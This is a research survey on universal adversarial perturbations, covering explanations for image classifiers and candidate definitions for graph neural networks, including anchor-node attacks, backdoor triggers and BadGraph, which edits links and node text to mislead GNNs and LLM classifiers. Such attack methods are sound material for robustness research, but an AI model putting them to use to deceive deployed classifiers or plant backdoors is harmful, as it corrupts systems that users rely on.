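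The random vector in the experiment fools far fewer images than the algorithm's own perturbation, which fools 85% at the same norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the algorithm searches for a good direction instead of taking a random one. Signs probably matter too. A random vector of length 2000 in a 100-dimensional space has a typical component of $2000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ along any given direction in that space. DeepFool's perturbations for CaffeNet have an average length of about 135, so a push of 200 is often enough, but half the time it points away from the boundary. The singular values do not depend on the signs of the normals, so they can't explain why one direction has the right sign for most images.

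In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved a theorem for flat boundaries. If the boundaries' normals lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, there is a vector $v$ of length at most $r\sqrt{ek}/\delta$, where $e \approx 2.718$, such that for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the images, either $v$ or $-v$ changes the label. For $k = 100$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is $82\,r$, much longer than the perturbation that worked on CaffeNet, and the theorem lets the attacker choose the sign for each image. They added that $k$ is usually larger than the number of classes in deep networks, which makes the bound weaker still. They concluded that flat boundaries explain only part of the vulnerability.

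### Dominant labels

Fooled images tend to receive the same few wrong labels. To show this for GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph of the labels, with an arrow from label $i$ to label $j$ if the perturbation caused most images of class $i$ to be classified as $j$. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows pointed to a single label. They called these labels dominant. The dominant labels emerged even though the algorithm was given no target label.

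A common target helps to solve the problem of signs. Consider a linear classifier that scores class $j$ by $w_j^\top x$, and suppose for simplicity that the vectors $w_j$ are orthogonal and have length 1. The normal from class $i$ towards class $c$ is $(w_c - w_i)/\sqrt{2}$. For any two starting classes $i$ and $j$, the inner product of these normals is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_c - w_i)^\top (w_c - w_j) = \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

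By the formula above, a vector only about 1.4 times as long as the distance to class $c$ would send images from every other class to $c$. Class $c$ will often not be an image's nearest alternative, so that distance may be much greater than the one DeepFool finds. Still, the example shows how pushing every image towards one label makes the normals point in similar directions.

The reason some labels dominate is less clear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hypothesized that these labels occupy large regions of image space. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) also reports that many fooled images in the VOC2012 collection received one of a few labels. The wrong label often came from the same category as the right one, as with cats and dogs, so the original label still has some influence on the result.

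*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) offers an explanation based on neural collapse, the tendency of a network's last-layer features (the numbers from which it computes the class scores) to become nearly identical for all images of a class late in training. A perturbation that works on one image of a class should then work on the rest. The paper's attack makes the features of the perturbed image point in as different a direction as possible from those of the clean image. It fooled VGG-16 on 98.4% of images and ResNet-152 on 95.6%. The features of the perturbed images gathered around one direction, which would explain why one label dominates the predictions. But because collapse makes images alike only within a class, it does not by itself explain why the same perturbation works on different classes.

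### Curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) attribute universal perturbations to a decision boundary that bends around the images, along the same directions for most of them. They call this bending positive curvature.

A circular decision boundary shows why curvature matters. Suppose an image is inside a circle of radius $R$, at distance 1 from the nearest point on the circle. If the image moves at right angles to the shortest route, it meets the circle after a distance of $\sqrt{2R-1}$, which is 3 for $R = 5$. It would never reach a flat boundary this way. The image also meets the circle if it moves in the opposite direction, so the sign of the perturbation doesn't matter. If the boundaries near many images curve in this way along one direction, a single vector in that direction can cross them all, even if their normals point in unrelated directions.

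The corresponding theorem assumes a subspace of $k$ dimensions in which, for almost every image, the boundary has curvature of at least $\kappa$ along most directions. With distances measured in units of $r$, there is then a universal perturbation of length at most

$$\kappa^{-1/2} + \kappa^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{k}} .$$

The perturbation fools at least a fraction $1-\delta-\beta$ of the images, where $\beta$ is the fraction of directions in the subspace that lack the required curvature. When the curvature is higher, a shorter perturbation suffices.

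To test the assumption, they used LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. For 100 training images, they averaged the matrices of second derivatives that describe how the boundary bends near each image, and kept the directions with the highest average curvature. The boundary was also positively curved along these directions near validation images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. These vectors were a fifth as long as ordinary random noise has to be to fool it on most of the images. The 2016 algorithm had a comparable fooling rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network less often.

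This is stronger evidence than the 38% on CaffeNet, because a random choice from the subspace works almost as well as a search, but it comes from a much smaller network. The cross-sections shown for CaffeNet's decision boundary curved sharply along the universal perturbation and were nearly flat along random directions.

According to the curvature account, many different universal perturbations exist because the subspace contains many directions, and retraining on a few perturbations fails because others remain. Perturbations transfer between networks because the networks partly share the subspace. For example, LeNet and another network trained on CIFAR-10 had several highly curved directions nearly in common.

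Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected the curved directions to classes by computing them separately for each class, using the boundary between that class and all others. On CIFAR-10, one direction for the class "frog" looks like faint diamond striping. Adding it to a photograph of a deer, or subtracting it, makes the network label the deer a frog, and other images respond similarly. Negatively curved directions have the opposite effect, making the network stop classifying images of frogs as frogs. Flat directions have almost no effect.

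Jetley and colleagues also reduced images to their components along selected directions. In many cases a fairly small number of highly curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, so the network relies on the same directions that make it vulnerable. Suppressing those directions should therefore reduce accuracy. When the researchers shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. The original per-image perturbations then fooled it on only 41.7% of images, but making them ten times as large raised the rate to 88.3%.

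### Sensitive directions in the hidden layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, leave the decision boundary out of the calculation. They look for a small change to the pixels that causes a large change in one of the network's hidden layers. If $f_\ell(x)$ is the output of layer $\ell$, a small perturbation changes it by approximately

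$$f_\ell(x+v) - f_\ell(x) \approx J_\ell(x)\,v ,$$

where the Jacobian $J_\ell(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the pixels. To find one $v$ for many images, they stack the Jacobians for a batch on top of one another and maximise

$$\sum_j \|J_\ell(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \qquad \text{with } \|v\|_\infty = 10 .$$

The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked matrix. Setting $q = 10$ gives most weight to the largest changes in the layer. For one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so the solution is computed with an iterative method that doesn't store the matrix and only needs the results of multiplying it and its transpose by vectors.

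With 64 images, the best perturbation fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. On VGG-19, 16 images were enough for 56%. The 2016 algorithm reached higher rates, but it needed about 3,000 images to match these. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so the images must share directions that the hidden layers are sensitive to.

Layers near the input generally gave better perturbations than later ones. Many of the patterns resembled the images that most strongly activate edge detectors, and the perturbations added many new edges to the photographs. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that most image networks learn to detect edges, which would also explain why the perturbations transfer.

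But the size of the change in a hidden layer is a poor predictor of the fooling rate. A large change matters only if the later layers turn it into a different label. In VGG-19, the perturbation with the 60% fooling rate came from a layer with a singular value of 785, while a later layer with a value of 3,064 gave only 52%. Khrulkov and Oseledets say that networks with larger singular values were generally easier to fool, but the four layers for which they list fooling rates do not support this. VGG-16 has the larger singular value in all four, yet its best fooling rate is lower than VGG-19's.

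Convolution is not necessary for a universal perturbation to work, although it applies the same edge filters to every part of every image. Ye and colleagues computed perturbations directly on three vision transformers of the DeiT family and fooled them on 83.5% to 92.5% of images. The corresponding rates for two ResNets similar in size to the smaller transformers were 95.4% and 96.4%. Perturbations from convolutional networks fooled the largest transformer, DeiT-B, on only 13% to 15% of images, so the two designs seem to be sensitive to different directions.

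### The perturbation as a feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue that a universal perturbation contains strong features of some class, and that the image acts as noise. This reverses the usual view, in which the perturbation is noise added to the image. Their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, also introduced DF-UAP.

They tested this by giving VGG-19 the image alone, the perturbation alone, and the two together, recording the scores for all 1,000 classes each time. They then used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none, to measure how closely the scores for the combination followed those for each part. They first checked this measure on sums of two ordinary photographs. When the network gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, that photograph had the higher correlation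 in 96% of cases.

For a universal perturbation with the target "sea lion", the scores for the perturbed image followed those for the perturbation alone and were almost uncorrelated with those for the original image. When moderate random noise was added instead, the scores followed those for the original image, with a correlation of 0.91. Perturbations computed for a single image had scores that correlated little with the combined result, because they only work together with the image they were made for. Untargeted universal perturbations also influenced the combined scores more than the image did, but less clearly. The feature account therefore fits targeted perturbations best.

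If the image acts only as noise, the attacker's choice of images should hardly matter. DF-UAP's results fit this prediction. The targeted success rate against GoogLeNet was between 58.9% and 60.0% whether the attacker used ImageNet or one of three unrelated photo collections. White images and random noise worked less well, however, so the attacker still needs images that resemble photographs. According to the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues, networks are also highly sensitive to fine detail, which may be why such a faint pattern can outweigh the whole image.

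What counts as a strong feature depends on the network. The "sea lion" perturbation for VGG-19 made VGG-19 classify 75.6% of images as "sea lion", and the closely related VGG-16 44.5%. On ResNet-152 the rate was only 0.01%, although the perturbation still caused errors on 35.4% of images.

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used a ResNet-18 and ten broad ImageNet classes, and cut random patches out of targeted universal perturbations. The patches with the highest success rates also looked most like the target class to a person. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or upwards, while per-image perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% after a shift of more than eight pixels.

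Next, they measured how much the perturbations reflect the real classes. They added a perturbation for a random target class to each training image, relabelled the image as that class, and trained a new network on these images. Only the perturbation connected each image to its new label. The network trained on per-image perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for the one trained on universal perturbations. The second result is better than chance but far below the first, although universal perturbations look more like their target. Some of the difference may arise because a network can memorise a few repeated patterns without learning anything about the classes.

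The number of images used to compute each perturbation made a difference as well:

| Images per perturbation | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

A perturbation that has to work on many images can use only features that work on all of them, and a new network can learn little about the actual classes from these features. Universal perturbations do contain features, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but those features reflect the particular network more than the real objects in a class.

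### Testing the accounts against each other

The accounts overlap a good deal. Jetley and colleagues stacked DeepFool perturbations into a matrix, much as in the 2016 experiment, and found that the singular vectors of that matrix were about as useful for classification as the highly curved directions. The curved directions also raise or lower the score of a class, so they can be described as features. Zhang and colleagues accept that universal perturbations act like features of a class but do not think curvature is needed to explain this.

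The two views differ on what should happen when the attacker subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it. If the pattern is just a feature of the target class, subtracting it should not make the network more likely to predict that class. If the boundary curves around the image, adding and subtracting should both work. Jetley and colleagues found that both did, which favours curvature for the directions they tested. But they had chosen those directions for their curvature, so the result may not hold for perturbations like Zhang and colleagues' sea lion pattern.

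More recent measurements complicate the curvature account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) developed a method that they say corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. They applied it to ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature was more often negative, meaning the boundary bends away from the image. The same was true in the subspaces where the boundary is closest.

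The 2017 theorem requires positive curvature only along some shared directions, so negative average curvature does not refute it. Paiton and colleagues also computed a separate subspace for each image, so their result does not show what different images share. But it is evidence against the general view that the boundary wraps around images wherever they are vulnerable. They also found that each image has many perpendicular directions along which the boundary is only slightly farther away than at its nearest point. With so many such directions, it is less surprising that different images share some.

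No one seems to have directly compared the accounts on the same networks yet. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists both the shared subspace of normals and the hidden-layer Jacobians as earlier explanations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds no consensus even on why ordinary adversarial examples exist. The best-supported conclusion, which the accounts share, is that a trained network responds to certain directions in much the same way whatever the image.

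That conclusion relies on two conditions. First, the inputs need a shared coordinate system, so that adding $v$ means the same thing each time. Images of a fixed size have one, because entry 500 of $v$ always changes the same colour value at the same position. Second, the images' sensitivities must be correlated, so that a change that moves one image towards a different label does the same for most others. With the orthogonal normals, the images still share coordinates, but the perturbation has to grow with $\sqrt{m}$, so the first condition is not enough on its own. A graph may not meet the first condition, since its nodes have no natural order.

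## What a universal perturbation could mean on a graph

### Why the image definition does not carry over

Node numbers in a graph are arbitrary, so the obvious counterpart of an image perturbation, a fixed list of adjacency matrix entries to flip, would not specify any particular structure. For example, "flip entry (3, 7)" can refer to a different pair of nodes if the graph is renumbered.

Consider a graph of seven nodes. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 5, 6 and 7 form another, and node 4 has links to nodes 3 and 5. Flipping entry (3, 7) of the adjacency matrix adds a link between the two triangles. If we swap the names of nodes 2 and 7, the graph keeps its shape, but nodes 3 and 7 are now in the same triangle, so flipping entry (3, 7) deletes one of its sides.

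The new names make no difference to a GCN. If $\Pi$ is the matrix that reorders the nodes, the renamed graph has features $\Pi X$, and $\hat{A}$ becomes $\Pi \hat{A} \Pi^\top$. One round of mixing then gives

$$(\Pi \hat{A} \Pi^\top)(\Pi X)\,W = \Pi\,(\hat{A} X W),$$

because $\Pi^\top \Pi = I$. ReLU treats each number separately and softmax treats each row separately, so every node keeps its prediction. The "same" flip therefore has two different effects on a network that sees no difference between the two graphs.

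Differences in graph size are another obstacle. Cora's 2,708 nodes form 3,665,278 pairs and Pol.Blogs's 1,222 nodes form 746,031, so a list of flips for one graph does not fit the other. Even within one graph, flipping a pair adds a link if the nodes are unconnected and deletes the link otherwise.

Finally, edits for different targets can interfere, because each edit also affects other nodes. Suppose an attacker links node $u$ to a target, and both then have a link count $\tilde{d}$ of 5. Node $u$'s features enter the target's mix with weight $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 5} = 0.2$. If the attacker links $u$ to a thousand such targets at once, the weight falls to about $1/\sqrt{5 \cdot 1000} = 0.014$. An attack's success rate thus depends on whether the attacker edits the graph for one target at a time or for all targets together.

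Node features are an exception, since entry 500 of the feature list means the same thing for every node. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive the feature perturbation that changes the class scores most in a GCN without its ReLU. If $\gamma$ limits the sum of the squared changes, the change to node $i$'s features is

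$$\Delta x_i = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{d}_i}{\sum_j \tilde{d}_j}}\;\, w_1 ,$$

where $w_1$ is the direction in feature space to which the network's combined weights respond most strongly. Every node gets the same vector, scaled by the square root of its link count. Multiplying this pattern by $\hat{A}$ leaves it unchanged, so the mixing doesn't dilute it. On graphs with continuous features, the attack kept 97% to 104% of its effect on four other kinds of GNN. This is probably the closest relative of an image perturbation, but it leaves the links alone and so says little about structural patterns.

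### A definition for graphs

For links, a rule has to take the place of the fixed vector. A rule $T$ takes a graph $G$ and a target node $t$ and returns an edited graph. Let $f(G)_t$ be the label that the network gives $t$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the graphs and targets come. The rule is universal if it never makes more than $\Delta$ edge flips and

$$\mathbb{P}_{(G,t)\sim\mu}\big(f(T(G,t))_t \neq f(G)_t\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

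The attacker must fix the rule $T$ in advance, and the probability has to hold for targets or graphs that the attacker did not use to choose it. If the network classifies whole graphs, the target is the graph itself and $t$ is not needed. Adding a fixed vector to every image is also such a rule, where the perturbation does not depend on the image.

This definition is too broad, however, because it also covers per-target attacks. An attacker can fix the instruction "run Nettack on the target" in advance, and it returns an edited graph within budget. The definition therefore needs to limit the information that $T$ may use, for example to the target's existing links to a few given nodes, or to the shape of the graph without the network's weights. A rule that succeeds with less information is stronger evidence of a shared weakness.

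### Four candidates

**The same nodes in one graph.** Suppose an attacker controls three accounts, P, Q and R, in a social network. Of the three, Ann is friends only with P, so attacking her means deleting that link and adding links to Q and R. Ben is friends with none of them, so he gets three new links. *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Zang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) calls such accounts anchor nodes and presents an attack, GUA, that searches for a set that works against most targets. The arbitrary numbering of nodes doesn't matter here, because P is the same account whichever user is attacked.

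The attacker can also inject new nodes, here accounts S and U, and reuse them against every target. The attacker first uses S to befriend a few existing members, including Ann. Attacking a member then means flipping that member's link to each new account, so Ann loses her link to S and gains one to U, while Ben, who had neither link, gains both. *GUAP* (Zang, Chen and Yuan, 2023) describes an attack of this kind. It leaves the links between existing members unchanged and tries to preserve the predictions for everyone except the target.

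Dai, Zhu and Luo (2020), in *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*, combine the two ideas. They link each target to three existing nodes of the class they want the model to assign it, and attach six fake nodes to those three. The fake nodes are two links from the target, so a two-layer GCN uses their features when it classifies the target.

**The same type of position.** A rule can also describe nodes by their place in the graph. A graphlet is a small connected subgraph that includes every link the full graph has among its nodes. Two nodes of a graphlet belong to the same orbit if some relabeling of its nodes puts one in the other's place and leaves the links unchanged. In the chain a–b–c, reversing the order swaps a and c, so the two ends share an orbit and b has its own. The rule "link the target to the end of a five-node chain" therefore applies to any graph containing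 such a chain, even though the end may be node 12 in one graph and node 803 in another.

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses two orbits on the outskirts of the graph to narrow the choice of nodes. Among the nodes that qualify, the attack picks the one that most increases a surrogate loss for the particular target, much as Nettack does. Suppose that 300 of Cora's 2,708 nodes qualify. Choosing one of 2,707 possible partners takes $\log_2 2707 \approx 11.4$ bits of information, and choosing one of 300 takes 8.2. The orbits would then determine 3.2 bits in advance, and the attack would compute the other 8.2 for each target. If it picked one of the 300 at random instead, the rule would be universal in the stricter sense.

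For a network that classifies whole graphs, a universal perturbation could be the same small subgraph created in every graph. The rule might be "pick four nodes at random and link every pair", which takes six edge flips if no pair is already linked and four if two pairs are. The claim would be that four fully linked nodes mislead the classifier in most graphs, whatever else the graphs contain.

| Candidate | What the attacker fixes | What the rule uses about the target | Use on a new graph |
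|---|---|---|---|
| Same nodes | A set of anchors | Its links to the anchors | None, since the anchors do not exist there |
| Same injected nodes | New nodes with their features and links | Its links to the new nodes | Needs new links to existing nodes |
| Same type of position | A description of the position | Which nodes in its graph fit the description | Possible |
| Same small subgraph | The subgraph and how to place it | Existing links where the subgraph goes | Possible |

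### Backdoor triggers

Backdoor attacks closely resemble the fourth candidate, but the attacker also alters the training data. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the attacker inserts a fixed subgraph, the trigger, into some of the training graphs and changes their labels to a chosen one, so the network learns to connect the trigger with that label. The attacker later inserts the same trigger into another graph by picking a few of its nodes uniformly at random and replacing the links among them with the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the network behaves normally on clean graphs and predicts the attacker's label when the trigger appears.

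A trigger's success shows that someone can plant a weakness during training, but a universal perturbation must exploit a weakness that ordinary training leaves behind. The relevant test is therefore to insert the subgraph into the inputs of a network trained on clean data. Triggers also need not be the same for every input. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts an attack that uses fixed patterns with GTA, which generates a trigger for each sample.

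### Targets, graphs and models

"Universal" has at least three senses in this literature. An attack is universal across targets if one rule works on most nodes of a graph. It is universal across graphs if the rule also works on graphs that weren't used to choose it. It is universal across models if one edited graph misleads networks with different designs or weights, which is also called transfer. None of these implies the others. For example, Nettack's perturbations transfer to other models, but Nettack computes new ones for each target.

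BadGraph is a clear case of universality across models alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, designed it for text-attributed graphs, in which each node comes with a text, such as a paper's title. They want one edited graph to mislead both GNNs and large language models (LLMs) that classify nodes from a written description of the graph. The attack has no access to the models it targets. For each target node, it proceeds as follows:

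1. A small GNN turns the nodes into lists of numbers, and the attack retrieves the nodes least similar to the target.
2. An LLM picks the neighbour most closely related to the target, and the attack deletes that link.
3. The LLM picks the least related of the retrieved nodes, and the attack adds a link to it.
4. The LLM takes a keyword from the new neighbour's text and rewrites the target's title around it.

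Only the procedure is the same for every target. The deleted neighbour, the new neighbour and the rewritten title all depend on the node under attack. Chen and colleagues report a relative performance drop of up to 76.3%, with the accuracy of the LLM DeepSeek-V3 on Cora falling from 71.9% to 17.0%. The table breaks this down and adds a GCN that receives the texts through SBERT, a model that converts text into numbers. Values are accuracies in percent on Cora.

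| Edits | GCN | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 71.9 |
| Random baseline | 79.0 | 65.9 |
| BadGraph, links only | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| BadGraph, text only | 80.2 | 25.6 |
| BadGraph, links and text | 56.0 | 17.0 |

Almost all the damage to DeepSeek comes from the text edits. Separately, the two kinds of edit lower the GCN's accuracy by 9 and 7 points, but together they lower it by 31. However, BadGraph's link edits alone do about as much harm as the random baseline, so the experiment is little evidence of a special structural weakness, even across models.

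Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2023) go further in the same direction in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*. Their attack, TANDIS, distorts a target's neighbourhood and requires no knowledge of the model or its task. It too is universal in a sense unrelated to reusing the same edit.

### How large is a small change?

The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets used on images in 2016 were about 4% of an average image's norm. Budgets on graphs look even smaller if the flips are divided by all the links in the graph. In its main setting on Cora, GUA flipped an average of 7.9 links per target, equal to about 0.15% of the graph's 5,278 links.

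Eight flips are a large change for the target, however. A node in Cora has 3.9 links on average. If an attacker adds eight links to a node that had four, the attacker has chosen two thirds of its neighbours. GUAP injects new nodes equal to 1% of the graph, or about 27 nodes on Cora, and flips the target's links to all of them. That is about seven times as many links as the average node has. Reporting flips relative to the target's degree would be more informative than reporting them relative to the graph.

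Researchers have also tried to capture whether anyone would notice the edits. People can look at a perturbed photograph, but not at a graph with thousands of nodes, so Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack a statistical test instead. It compares the degree distributions of the original and the edited graph. In many real networks the share of nodes with $x$ links falls roughly as $x^{-\alpha}$, and they estimate the exponent by

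$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1},$$

where the sum covers the $n$ nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ links. They do this for the original graph, for the edited graph and for the two sets of degrees pooled. The test statistic $\Lambda$ is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using two separate exponents instead of one common exponent. If both sets of degrees follow the same law, $\Lambda$ has approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

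A conventional test would reject the hypothesis that two samples share a distribution when $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance 5% of the time. Nettack is much stricter and accepts an edit only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. Two independent samples from the same distribution would exceed that threshold 95% of the time. With 2,000 nodes in the sum, the threshold lets $\alpha - 1$ change by only about 0.2%.

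The test, though strict, depends only on degrees. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that an attacker could rewire the entire graph and still pass. Suppose the attacker replaces two links, a–b within class A and c–d within class B, with a–d and c–b. All four nodes keep their degrees, but both new links join nodes from different classes. Repeating such swaps can destroy the graph's homophily while $\Lambda$ stays at exactly zero.

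Other averages over the whole graph have the same limitation. When Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 nodes of the OGBN-Arxiv citation network, DeepSeek's accuracy on the targets fell from 64.6% to 22.9%, yet the average homophily of the links only fell from 0.8184 to 0.8182. They count this as evidence of stealth, but it is equally a sign that such an average cannot be used to detect what happened to individual targets.

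### Edits that change the true label

An adversarial example is supposed to leave the correct answer as it was. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a faint perturbation, but it is much less clear that a node still belongs to its class after an attacker has replaced most of its neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues therefore compare the network $f$ with a reference classifier $g$ that stands in for the truth. In their definition, an edit is adversarial only if three conditions hold:

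- $f$ and $g$ agree on the target in the original graph;
- $g$ gives the target the same label after the edit;
- $f$ gives it a different one.

A real graph doesn't come with such a $g$, so they generated synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Nodes of the same class are linked with probability 0.63% and nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%, so a typical node has about as many links of each kind as a node in Cora. The features of the two classes have means $K$ standard deviations apart. Because they know how the graphs were generated, they can calculate the most likely class of any node from its features and links, and they use this calculation as $g$.

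Under this recipe, each link to a node of class A multiplies the odds in favour of class A by $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$. For a node with four such links, the links alone give odds of $4.2^4 \approx 311$ to 1 for class A. Adding four links to class B cancels this exactly, and adding eight makes the odds 311 to 1 for class B. Unless the node's features strongly favour class A, a network that changes its prediction after eight added links is giving the best available answer.

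Gosch and colleagues measured how often this happens by linking each test node to nodes of the other class. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed.

| Links added | $K = 1$ | $K = 3$ | $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Degree + 2 | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The effect depends on how informative the features are. At $K = 5$, the features alone identify the class with 99.3% accuracy, so a few false links hardly matter. At $K = 1$, their accuracy is only 68.4%, and Nettack's standard budget of degree plus two can change the most likely class of nearly every node.

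Gosch and colleagues also found true adversarial examples within the same budgets, so some attacks on graphs are genuine. They found the opposite fault too, which they call over-robustness: a network keeps its prediction even though the most likely class has changed. For a GCN at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the target's degree and a deliberately weak attack, 30.3% of the measured robustness was over-robustness. Their evidence from real graphs is indirect. On Cora-ML, for example, half of the nodes with a single link kept their predicted class through more than ten changes under a similar weak attack. The researchers suspect over-robustness in the most stable cases, but they can't confirm it without a reference classifier.

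Adding false citations to a genetics paper does not change its true label, so for a security assessment, an attack that causes a misclassification this way has done real harm. But a classifier given only the edited graph cannot distinguish the false citations from real ones, and even the best possible classifier would make the same mistake. The attack's success therefore shows that false data causes errors, which is a weaker claim than that GNNs share a structural flaw.

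The distinction matters most for attacks that surround the target with nodes of one class. Zang and colleagues report that 99.9% of the targets GUA fooled were assigned the anchors' class. With eight flips on a node that has about four links, a good reference classifier might often assign that class too. BadGraph raises the same doubt about text. Its prompt instructs the LLM to make the new title fit the other node's category, so a model that reclassifies the paper may be classifying the new title correctly.

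A fooling rate can therefore include many cases that are not adversarial. Suppose a network classifies every target correctly on Gosch and colleagues' graphs with $K = 1$. An attack then links each target to four nodes of the other class, and the network changes its prediction for 80% of the targets. These links also change the most likely class for 66.6% of the targets, so only between 13.4% and 33.4% of the targets are adversarial cases. The fooling rate would be at least 2.4 times their actual share.

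## Attacks that use the same few nodes against every target

GUA, the anchor-node attack that Zang and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the most direct graph counterpart of a universal image perturbation. On Cora, flipping each target's links to the same eight or so anchors changes the predicted label of 84% of nodes, which is close to the fooling rates for images in 2016. The anchors may work only because they all belong to the same class, so this result isn't evidence that they hold special positions in the graph.

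### How GUA finds its anchors

GUA describes the attack by a vector $p$ with one entry per node, where $p_j = 1$ makes node $j$ an anchor. To attack target $i$, it replaces each entry in the target's row of the adjacency matrix, and the matching entry in its column, by

$$A'_{ij} = (1-p_j)\,A_{ij} + p_j\,(1-A_{ij}).$$

The link stays the same if $p_j = 0$ and flips if $p_j = 1$. There are about $7 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose eight anchors from Cora's 2,708 nodes, which is too many to try. GUA therefore lets the entries of $p$ take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. With $p_j = 0.3$, a missing link gets weight 0.3 and an existing one drops to 0.7, which makes it possible to compute gradients.

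The search then follows the 2016 image algorithm almost line by line.

| Step | Image algorithm | GUA |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $v = 0$ | $p = 0$ |
| Visit | Each training image | Each training node |
| Skip if | $v$ already changes the label | Flipping by $p$ already changes the label |
| Otherwise | Add DeepFool's smallest push on the pixels | Add a DeepFool-like push on the target's links |
| Keep within budget | Project $v$ to norm $\xi$ | Project $p$ to $\ell_2$ norm $\xi$, then clip its entries to between 0 and 1 |
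| After each pass | Measure the fooling rate | Round entries above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0, then measure the fooling rate |

The rounding is the main addition. A vector of many small entries might fool every training node and still round to no anchors. Because of the rounding, the attacker also does not set the number of anchors directly. A vector of norm $\xi$ has fewer than $4\xi^2$ entries above 0.5, but the actual number varies between runs, so the reported anchor counts are averages, such as 7.9.

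### Success rates and baselines

Against a GCN, GUA succeeded on 84.21% of nodes in Cora with an average of 7.9 anchors, 77.07% in Citeseer, and 43.06% in Pol.Blogs with 26.6 anchors. Randomly chosen anchors succeeded on 22.00% of nodes in Cora, so the choice of anchors matters.

A much simpler way of choosing nodes works nearly as well, however. If the attacker skips the search and takes nodes of one class that the GCN classifies with high confidence, the success rate on Cora is 79.64%. The improvement over random anchors is 93% as large as GUA's.

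The anchors also transfer between models. Zang and colleagues report that six anchors gave success rates above 80% on Cora for the GCN and three other models: the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and DeepWalk and node2vec, which learn node representations from random walks along the links. This transfer has a simpler explanation than the shared sensitive directions suggested by transfer between image networks. All four models place linked nodes close together, so in any of them a target with eight new neighbours from one class will resemble a member of that class.

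Of the nodes GUA fooled, 99.9% took the anchors' class, and GUA never fooled a node that was already in that class. Both results support this explanation. Universal image perturbations also have dominant labels, but on graphs the dominant label is the anchors' class.

With $C$ classes of equal size, anchors from one class can therefore fool at most a fraction $1 - 1/C$ of the nodes.

| Graph | Classes | Ceiling with equal classes | GUA |
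|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Citeseer | 6 | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| Pol.Blogs | 2 | 50.0% | 43.1% |

Real classes differ in size, so the actual ceiling is higher if the anchors come from a small class and lower if they come from a large one. Still, the pattern suggests that Pol.Blogs is much less resistant than its success rate implies, because GUA fooled most of the nodes it could have fooled there. The same ceiling applies to a linear image classifier with two classes.

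Adding more anchors doesn't help GUA much. Zang and colleagues later ran it with 29 anchors on Cora and 45 on Pol.Blogs, and the success rates rose only to 86.5% and 48.4%.

### A vote among neighbours

A simple model explains why a handful of anchors is enough. Suppose a target has $d$ neighbours, and each of them, like the target itself, contributes $+1$ in favour of the target's original class. Each of $k$ anchors contributes $-1$ in favour of its own class. If the network takes a plain average with equal weights, the target's value after the attack is

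$$\frac{(d+1) - k}{(d+1) + k},$$

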